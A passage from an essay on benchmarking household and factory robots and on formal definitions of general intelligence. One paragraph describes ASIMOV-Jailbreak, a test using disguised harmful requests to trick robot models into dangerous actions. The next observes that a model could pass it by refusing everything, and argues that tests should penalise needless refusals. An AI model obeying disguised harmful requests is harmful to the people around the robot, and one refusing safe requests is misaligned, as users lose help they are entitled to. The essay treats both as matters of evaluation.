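The more recent *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that control robot arms, including π0.5, in scenes with simulated people. The best success rate was 53 percent when the robot had to follow a person's gesture or demonstration, and 50 percent when it had to work with the person, for example to hand over an object. When a person interfered with the robot's work, each model succeeded only 10 percent of the time. The models kept the steps in the right order but failed to give way, keep clear or recover afterwards. Each task had only 10 test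 episodes, so small differences between models mean little.

Practice with simulated people helped a real robot. Adding simulated interactions to one model's training raised its average success on three physical tasks from 10 to 43 percent, though the robot still failed more often than it succeeded.

HRIBench also measures whether a robot recognises contradictory instructions. The robot in the flat must also decide which one to follow. The household might let the grandfather decide about his own room and his daughter decide about her child, but give no weight to a visitor's request for the spare keys. The robot should not treat the grandfather as an intruder just because he interrupts its work. It could pick up the broken cup at once, because the child is in danger, and leave the rest of the kitchen until it has asked his daughter.

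### Moving among people

A robot that only has to cross a room must still avoid startling people or getting in their way. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a real wheeled robot and 30 volunteers in a 4 by 5 metre area. It compared eight control programs in eight situations, including passing someone in a corridor, crossing a group's path and dealing with someone who deliberately blocked the way. Each program was run five times in each situation, for a total of 320 runs.

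The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 runs. It hit a person in 7 and an object in 8, ran out of time in 24, and failed because of navigation errors in 3. Its top speed was 0.6 metres per second, slower than most people walk. The volunteers also wore markers, and ten cameras supplied the robot with everyone's position, which is help that a household robot would lack.

The volunteers rated the robot without knowing which program was running. One program succeeded in all 40 runs, yet scored only 2.25 out of 5 for how it passed people in a corridor, where another program scored 3.85.

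Keeping further away did not guarantee a better rating either. In one situation, the robot turned into a narrow passage as a person came out. The program that kept the greatest average distance, 0.83 metres, got the lowest rating, 2.38, while the one with the highest rating, 3.85, averaged 0.50 metres. The lowest-rated program tended to stop at the corner just as the person appeared, and it failed four times out of five, which probably annoyed people more than a close pass would have. With only five runs for each program, these differences are tendencies at best.

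### When norms differ

Many norms are harder to measure than distance because nobody states them. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes, each with a polite and an impolite way to reach the same goal. The norms included waiting in a queue, not interrupting, staying out of private rooms and asking before taking someone's belongings. The models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 percent. When the researchers stated the rule, the models followed it in 63.8 percent.

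The models seem to have had the most trouble detecting that a norm applied. Gemini 3 Pro followed 21.6 percent of the norms without help. Giving it general norms from a large database raised this only to 24.5 percent, but describing the relevant facts of the scene, without mentioning any norm, raised it to 67.1 percent. A household robot may therefore benefit more from detecting that a bedroom door is closed than from having a longer list of rules about bedrooms.

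A serious objection to scores like these is that norms differ between households and cultures, so no single answer key can be right for everyone. For example, NormAct includes a norm of giving priority to elders, which some elders would expect and others would resent. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a universal standard.

Tests of personal space set different minimum distances. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) requires a robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from people, *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) uses 1.0 metre, and *Beyond Isolation* (2026) counts anything under 1.2 metres as a violation. A robot that passes a person at 0.8 metres would satisfy RoboSense but break the other two rules. The choice of distance can affect which robot wins, since personal space makes up 30 percent of the RoboSense score.

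One reply is that a test doesn't need a universal answer key if the people present judge the robot, as they did in RESONATE. This answers much of the objection well. The volunteers in RESONATE were Italians aged 20 to 40, most of them somewhat familiar with robots. Their ratings may not predict what a frail man of 80 would want, but a tester can ask him.

People may rate a robot generously because it is new or charming, and they can't object to something they didn't see, such as the robot reading a letter on the woman's desk. Testers could reduce these problems by recording the household's rules in advance and checking the robot's actions against them. They could also have the same people rate a human helper who does the same jobs, since a strict family would be strict with both. Some requirements, such as not knocking anyone over, should apply whatever the ratings are. If the woman and her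 father disagree about how the robot behaved, the tester should report both ratings, because an average would hide the disagreement.

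## What practical tasks must the agent be able to carry out?

The robot may be polite to the woman in the flat and still fail to clean her kitchen. To clean it, the robot has to find the dustpan, sweep up the cup, mop up the milk, wash the pans and take out the rubbish, and each of these jobs consists of many smaller movements. The Decoder describes a video in which a humanoid running Figure's Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row. Figure called this the longest autonomous task a humanoid had ever performed, but gave no error rates.

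The robot also has to work in a place it doesn't know. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot performance from the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a company can design a factory around its robots and keep it stable, whereas a home changes constantly. Owners shouldn't have to retrain a robot after buying new pans. Making coffee is much harder in a stranger's kitchen, which is why doing it there has become a well-known proposal for testing AGI.

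People leave many of their goals unstated. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* gives the example of a robot making dinner. The robot has to know what "spicy" means locally, whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf, and that the aunt visiting tonight can't eat gluten or dairy. If it drops the butter, it has to think of a substitute.

Some mistakes in a home are also permanent. A factory robot that puts a part in the wrong box can usually take it out again, but a household robot can't restore a shrunken jumper or recover a letter once the rubbish has been collected.

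### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution, arguing that seeing and moving have evolved for about a billion years but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000.

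In 2026, AI systems can prove major theorems but still struggle to load a washing machine. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. None got any laundry into the washing machine.

Moravec's point about mobility holds less well today. Every model in the same test walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, and real robots now do backflips. Handling objects is still difficult, and Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, explained why to Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*. A backflip requires a robot to understand its own body, he said, but making scrambled eggs requires it "to understand the world". A one-year-old can't make scrambled eggs either, so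 the chores that robots fail at today are harder than the skills Moravec had in mind.

The gap is also narrowing, partly because of progress in language models, which were already good at exams. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the results after five iterations as "astonishingly good". Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed for robots. Across the five benchmarks it tracks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three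 months.

In these figures, more than half of the tasks fall below 80 percent, and the models are often slow. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese industry report, puts a single decision by GPT-6 Astra at 18.56 seconds. Two such decisions would use up the 37 seconds that a BMW production line allows for loading a part. In one trial, the model took four hours to put a pen in a pen holder, at a cost of $55.

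The models' performance also depends on how developers connect them to the robot. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Models still do worse at chores than at exams, as Moravec's paradox describes, but results from the last few months give little reason to expect that gap to last.

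### How errors add up

A robot can be good at every step of a chore and still be bad at the chore. Suppose that a job has 20 steps, that the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 0.98, and that one failure ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the probability of finishing is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

If a robot has a 1 in 50 chance of failing at each step, and one failed step ends the job, it has about a 67% chance of finishing a 20-step job. For a job of 61 steps, like Figure's dishwasher demonstration, the chance falls to 29%.

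Now suppose the robot notices half of its failures and retries each of those once, with the same 0.98 chance of success. It gets through a step if it succeeds immediately, or if it fails, notices and succeeds on the second try:

$$0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.9898.$$

The chance of finishing all 20 steps is then 0.9898<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.81. The table shows how that chance changes with the share of failures the robot notices.

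| Failures noticed | 20 steps (%) | 61 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 29 |
| Half | 81 | 54 |
| All | 99 | 98 |

A robot that never noticed its mistakes would have to fail on only about 1 percent of steps, instead of 2 percent, to reach the same 81 percent success rate. Noticing and recovering from half of its failures therefore helps a robot about as much as failing half as often.

The calculation is too optimistic, partly because steps are rarely independent. A small early mistake can make later steps harder. If the robot puts a bowl in the dishwasher at a bad angle, for example, the plates may not fit. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TongSIM*, call this error accumulation and describe it as a critical challenge in long simulated tasks such as cooking.

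The calculation also assumes that the robot can retry every failed step, but some failures are permanent, such as breaking the last clean glass. If a quarter of its failures were permanent, the robot would finish only about 90 percent of 20-step jobs, even if it noticed and retried all the others. To avoid permanent failures, it has to check an action before carrying it out.

Checking a robot's movements before it makes them seems to help. In a test described by 数智前线, GPT-6 Astra reviewed the movements a vision-language-action model proposed, and the success rate rose from 5.83 to 25.83 percent without new training data or retraining. The robot still failed about three times out of four, so checking can't fully make up for a lack of skill.

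A robot can also check some of its work as it goes. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a planning model that estimates its own progress and success during a chore. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a newer version is 91.3 percent accurate at identifying key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error that small would be acceptable when deciding whether a pan is clean, but nearly a second of extra pouring can overfill a small cup.

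### Results in simulators

Artificial Analysis used the same robot and ten types of task throughout its test. The robot was a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting, layout and objects.

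GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Thirty of Astra's successes came from three tasks it never failed: playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart at a conveyor. Its skills were therefore very uneven, which the average doesn't show. Some pass marks were also lower than a homeowner would want. A model could spill up to 20 percent of the water and still pass the plant-watering task.

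The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge used longer chores, 50 of the 1,000 everyday activities simulated in BEHAVIOR-1K. Every team used the same simulated robot, which had wheels and two arms, and had access to 10,000 demonstrations recorded by people controlling the robot remotely. For the scored attempts, the organisers changed the starting positions of objects, and the software had to work alone. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26 percent, even though the contest gave partial credit for unfinished chores.

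The BEHAVIOR software had far more training on its tasks than the language models in the Artificial Analysis test, but it got the lower score. That score doesn't show that the software was worse, because its chores were longer, its contest took place about a year earlier, and the scoring rules were different.

### Results with real robots

Butter-Bench, published by the company Andon Labs in 2025, tests practical judgement with a robot that has almost no physical skill. A language model controls a robot vacuum cleaner, which has no arms, to help somebody who wants butter. It has to find the package that probably contains butter, take it to the person, check whether the person has moved, and wait until the package has been picked up. The robot, the building and the kind of errand stayed the same, and the models had no special training.

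The best model scored 40 percent, while people averaged 95 percent. The models had the most trouble with planning routes of several stages and with social understanding. Poor dexterity can't explain the result, because the robot was a vacuum cleaner with no fingers. The models tested are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do with the same robot.

A more recent test, the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 benchmark, requires manual dexterity. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the benchmark uses real two-armed robots at fixed workstations, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.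 Another task was to find a hidden marker pen, which is similar to looking for glasses under a newspaper.

The highest success rate, 96 percent, comes from two car factories. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a vision-language-action model that Google DeepMind released in November. Together with a planning model, it controlled a humanoid called Apollo 2 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports the success rate and that the robot worked autonomously, but adds that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the job took or the pace of the line.

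Here nearly everything stayed the same, including the robot, the kind of object and the job. The model also received extra training. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of this training and fell only slightly on the real line.

The meaning of 96 percent also depends on whether a success is one bracket placed correctly or a whole container filled correctly. A robot that places each bracket correctly 96 percent of the time would fill a container of ten correctly about 66 percent of the time. To fill 96 percent of those containers correctly, it would have to place each bracket correctly about 99.6 percent of the time.

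The same model did less well on some household jobs in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93 percent for closing a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model used for comparison scored 0 percent with the dustpan. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists 32 percent on a dustpan task for the company's previous release, using an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands. The two dustpan tests must have differed, perhaps in the robot, the hand or the rubbish, so comparing the 32 percent with the 52 percent would give the wrong idea of how much the models had improved.

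Humanoid.guide also lists 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent for screwing one in, and 44 percent for tying a rubbish bag. A person who can do one of these jobs can nearly always do the others, so success at one household task is much weaker evidence of general household skill in a robot than in a person.

### Homes the robot had not seen

The ability to cope with new places matters most in homes. Rivière and Denain looked for evidence of this ability in six household tasks and found it in two, folding laundry and tidying, which models from Physical Intelligence had done in unfamiliar homes with new objects. Transfer to new homes was essentially untested for kitchen cleaning, watering plants, cooking and taking out the rubbish.

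Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 partly on data from robots in about 100 homes, then tested it in other homes, where the rooms and objects were new but the robot's body and the general kind of chore were the same. The robot in the flat would need to cope with new rooms and objects to clean a kitchen on its first morning, but it would also have to handle changes that these trials did not cover. Rivière and Denain mention unfamiliar appliance controls, a nearly full dishwasher, and food dried onto a plate.

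Their survey dates from February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and some of the gaps it identifies may close soon. The founder of the robot maker Unitree, quoted by 数智前线, thinks robots may be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots to take five to ten years to become part of daily life. Both men work for companies that benefit from optimism about robots. The two forecasts may be compatible, because a robot could tidy one room in a demonstration years before a family could depend on it.

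The Robot Olympics, a challenge designed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, shows how much those two achievements can differ. It tests everyday skills such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. Holson expected some tasks to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do, and explains that developers train them by having a person teleoperate the robot through a task hundreds of times.

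Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's average success rate on these tasks was about 52 percent, although the headline was that robots beat the test in months. They add that the company had collected up to nine hours of training data for most of the tasks. The robot that used a key had trained with a particular lock, and nobody showed that it could open another. This was impressive progress in robot dexterity, but a household would want a higher success rate.

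### Why 96 percent and 61 percent cannot be ranked

The factory robot's 96 percent can't be compared directly with the simulated humanoid's 61 percent, because the main trials have little in common, as the table shows. In all of them, though, software controlled the robot during the scored attempts, with no person steering it remotely.

| Trial | Body | What changed between attempts | Preparation | Best result (%) |
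|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Simulated humanoid | Room, layout, objects and details of ten tasks | Five practice attempts per task | 61 |
| BEHAVIOR, 2025 | Simulated wheeled robot with two arms | Positions of objects in 50 chores | 10,000 demonstrations in all | 26, with partial credit |
| Butter-Bench | Real robot vacuum | Stage of one errand | None | 40 |
| Ember-0 | Real two-armed workstation | Sixteen tasks at a fixed bench | General-purpose model | 41 |
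| Mercedes-Benz | Real humanoid | Position of brackets in a bin | A few weeks of training | 96 |

A success rate applies only to the tasks tested. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61 percent in one test and 41 percent in another during the same month, though the model had not become worse. If Artificial Analysis had tested only the conveyor task, which is the most like factory work, the model would have scored 100 percent and appeared to beat Apollo 2. Concluding that it was better would also be unsound, because it made only ten attempts at that task, all in simulation.

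The Mercedes-Benz robot had a few weeks of preparation for one job, while the model in the Artificial Analysis test had a little practice at each of ten. Nobody has published the factory robot's score on the ten simulated tasks or GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the brackets, so either system might do better on both. To rank them, a tester would have to give them the same tasks and the same opportunity to prepare.

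The success rate a robot needs also depends on the user and the task. Rivière and Denain report that robots picking items in warehouses succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and that Amazon's Vulcan calls a person when it can't handle an item. By that standard, a robot that fails once in 25 attempts might need too much attention on a production line. A homeowner could be pleased with a lower rate for tidying toys, because a toy in the wrong box does little harm, but the same rate would be unacceptable for handling boiling water.

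### Judging everyday hazards

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) opens in an imagined care home of 2036 with the request "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." A robot could fill the tub without spilling and still injure the person who asked. Many buildings store hot water at 60°C, which can cause a serious burn within seconds. British safety guidance sets a limit of 44°C for baths in care homes, where residents may be slow to feel the heat or unable to get out.

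Without being told, the robot has to infer that "toasty" means pleasantly warm, check the temperature before the grandfather gets in, and keep the four-year-old away from the hot tap in the meantime. Water that the woman finds comfortable could be too hot for her father, so the robot has to allow for that too.

Ordinary success rates are a poor measure of this kind of judgement because a scald and a misplaced towel each count as one failure. Rachman and colleagues also point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. Most might be harmless, but a tester would have to record the effect of each mistake as well as the total.

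Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test hazard judgement more directly. The original version, from 2025, uses hospital injury records to create situations in which a model must judge whether an action would be acceptable. ASIMOV-2.0 adds videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, to test whether the model can identify when to intervene. It also tests whether the model stays within limits such as the weight a robot may lift. Injury records are a sensible source because they contain ordinary accidents that designers might not think of, but they will miss mistakes that only a robot would make, such as failing to detect that a pan is hot because its gripper has no temperature sensor.

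A new version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, uses hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones to test whether people can trick a robot's model into dangerous actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. The higher score is for a general-purpose model, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moved Apollo 2's arms in the factories.

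This greatly improves resistance to deliberate misuse, but the person asking for a toasty bath isn't trying to trick anyone. A model could score 100 percent on harmful requests by refusing everything, so a test for household robots must also include safe requests and penalise needless refusals.

Recognising a hazard described in a question is also easier than avoiding it during a physical task. A language model may correctly answer that water at 60°C is too hot to bathe in, but the robot could still scald the grandfather if it has no thermometer and judges the temperature by the steam.

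## How can generality be defined and measured?

Because robot trials use different tasks, their results seldom show which machine is better. A shared test would solve that but still cover only a tiny part of what the woman in the flat might ask for. Tomorrow she may want the robot to descale the kettle, fold a pram or find out why the fridge smells. Nobody can test every possible task because the list has no end, which is also the starting point of the Tong test.

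Anyone who calls a machine general has to choose which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, how to combine the scores and where to set the pass mark. "Levels of AGI" offers pass marks, such as matching the median skilled adult, but leaves the choice of tasks open.

Different definitions of generality can lead to opposite verdicts on the same machine. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived with its Astra model or be imminent. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports three researchers' views. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less reading than today's models need. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. They disagree mostly about what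 "general" requires, and only partly about what the models can do.

### Rewards across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) use the widest range of tasks, counting every task that a computer could in principle simulate.

Legg and Hutter informally describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and earns a dollar if it is right. Housework fits the same scheme if a clean floor earns a reward.

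An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of the rewards it can expect in all these environments, with a weight for each:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

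The weights have to differ because a finite total can't be spread equally over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, an agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well on average.

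Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. An agent that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score 0.078, or 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it could only play chess.

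Unequal weights also let Legg and Hutter answer a common objection, that universal intelligence is impossible. Some critics drew this conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it weights problems unequally.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing *K* with a measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

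A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the "reference machine" that runs it, much as the length of a recipe depends on the language. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice can change scores almost arbitrarily. Their reference machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With such weights, almost any policy, however foolish, can score close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter had proposed as the most intelligent possible, can score close to the minimum. Hutter, who had helped to invent the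 measure, and Leike called it "entirely subjective". The weights in their proof are contrived, but researchers have no agreed way to pick out a natural reference machine.

The measure is also poorly suited to housework. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits account for nearly the whole score. A 12-letter word in a computer file takes up about 100 bits. A program that described the flat, with its milk, its newspaper and its grandfather, would surely be longer, so a robot could learn to run the household perfectly and hardly raise its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Rejecting it seems right for a household robot, because the woman cares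 about the tasks in her home however long their shortest descriptions are.

### How efficiently an agent learns

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring skill alone misses what intelligence is, because developers can use built-in knowledge or practice to give a system as much skill as they like at a given task, and the system may still be useless at the next one. A plain success rate, like those from the robot trials, doesn't account for how much preparation a system had.

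Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes

$$\text{value} \times \text{expected}\left[\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a stated range of tasks.

Most of these quantities come from program lengths. Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contained before training. Experience is the relevant new information that training offered, relative to the length of the solution, including every repetition that a slow learner needs. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution still missing given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that handled the training examples perfectly. If that program also works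 in the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score, because the system did not have to handle anything new.

Suppose two robots start with the same knowledge, measured as 0.2, and learn to load an unfamiliar dishwasher equally well. Let value and skill be 1 and the generalisation difficulty 0.5 for both. If the first robot needs experience measured as 0.3, it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. If the second needs 0.8, it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Someone who measured only how well they load the dishwasher would rate them the same.

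This is useful information for a household, which will buy new pans and won't want to spend hours teaching the robot to handle each one. But the formula again relies on shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general. It would also be very hard to measure how much a model had already learned about dishwashers from the internet.

Chollet's practical solution is to use tasks that require only the knowledge people are born with: that objects persist, that agents have goals, and the basics of number and geometry. He would exclude machines with more built-in knowledge than that. His benchmark ARC, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, uses grid puzzles because they require no other knowledge. Housework can't meet this condition because it requires learned knowledge, such as what a dishwasher is.

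The tester also still has to choose the tasks. Chollet leaves the tester to decide how much each task is worth and what level of skill counts as solving it, and calls both decisions subjective.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. The doubt is stronger for generality. A machine that had learned every household job slowly and at great expense would score low on Chollet's measure, yet it could do every job. Legg and Hutter had made a similar point about computing resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's measure is better suited to predicting how a robot will handle a new task than to describing what it can do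 today, and a buyer would want to know both.

### Success up to a given difficulty

Legg, Hutter and Chollet each combine breadth and ability in a single number. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate the two. They ask whether a system could be general without being very intelligent, as an assistant might be if it could do a wide range of tasks but only simple ones. Musser illustrates the same distinction with the opposite case, a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

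Low variation in an agent's scores across tasks can be a misleading measure of breadth. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of two invented agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first agent's scores have a variance of 0.016 and the second's 0.203, so the first looks more general. But each task consists of several items, and some tasks are harder than others. The second agent does consistently well on easy items, but its performance drops sharply on harder ones. The first agent is unreliable at every level of difficulty and gets every item wrong in one of the four subject areas. Those failures don't show up in the variance because they are scattered across the tasks.

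The team therefore calls an agent fully general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Its capability Ψ, spread *S* and generality Γ are then

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}.$$

The table applies this to three imaginary robots, with household tasks that range in difficulty from 0 to 10.

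| Robot | What it can do | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Every task up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 |
| Erratic | Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| Modest | Every task up to difficulty 2, none above | 2 | 0 |

The steady and erratic robots are equally capable, but the steady one is far more general. The modest robot is as general as the steady one but much less capable. A low spread also makes a robot more predictable. If the woman sees the steady robot manage a job, she can rely on it for anything easier, whereas the erratic robot might carve a roast and then fail to close a drawer.

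The team applied the measure to people, animals and machines, using a version that runs from −1 to 1, where an agent that does equally well at every difficulty scores 0. Among 496 people solving mazes, generality averaged 0.31 and was almost uncorrelated with capability (0.03). Two programs did very well at completing series of letters but were less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. They solved some hard series that advanced through the alphabet in regular steps, but missed easy ones that followed another pattern. In a different test, though, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

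These results are good evidence that an agent's breadth and ability can differ. But each test used one kind of task, such as mazes or letter series, so the results are weak evidence about anything as broad as housework.

The results also depend on how the tester measures difficulty. When the team compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general by one measure, while a support vector machine, a quite different program, was the most general by another.

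This choice matters even more for robots because of Moravec's paradox. A machine might be able to prove theorems but not load a washing machine. If the tester ranks tasks by how many people fail at them, the machine has low generality because it fails at the easy task and succeeds at the hard one. If the tester ranks tasks by how many machines fail at them, the same machine looks very general. Ranking by human failures makes more sense for embodied AGI, since the claim is about matching people.

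### Ten abilities from human tests

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, takes its tasks from the tests that psychologists give to people. It counts an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this exact, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test results. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

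| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only these two models and none from 2026. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that could prove a famous conjecture would score no higher there. This cap is reasonable in a measure of breadth, because it prevents a model from making up for a poor memory by getting better at mathematics.

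Besides motor skills and touch, the definition leaves out what psychologists call kinesthetic abilities, the skilled use of one's own body. Its closest tasks include working out from a picture which way to pull a suitcase's zip, humming along to a beat, and drawing circles quickly with a computer mouse. A machine could therefore score 100 without ever having lifted a cup. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

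A tester could add bodily abilities, but the total score would depend on how many were added. If GPT-5 got 0 on one extra ability, such as gripping, its total would fall from 57 to 52 percent. If the tester divided bodily skill into five abilities and GPT-5 got 0 on all of them, its total would fall to 38 percent.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter criticised the use of human tests for machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a few hours of testing can reveal a lot about a person. But a machine made up of separate programs for number series, shape puzzles and analogies could get a respectable score and be almost useless at anything else. This is a serious concern for robots, since one that is good at unscrewing light bulbs can be bad at screwing them in. Under *A Definition of AGI*, testers reduce the risk by checking whether a system can do a kind of task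 in general, and by rephrasing questions that it may have seen in training. They still can't assume that a machine with high marks in ten areas will do well in an eleventh.

Another dispute concerns the score of 0 for storing memories. Developers often work around a model's poor memory by giving it a very long text to read each time or letting it search through documents. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create a brittle illusion of generality. One could reply that people also keep notebooks, and that the woman in the flat would be happy with a robot that used a file to look up where the dustpan is kept. The paper's better argument is that long texts stop working for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A tester could check this by letting the robot keep its notes and seeing whether it still knew the household's habits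 a month later.

The paper concedes that its equal weights are one option among many and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 points with no long-term memory, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. The paper therefore recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

### How to combine uneven scores

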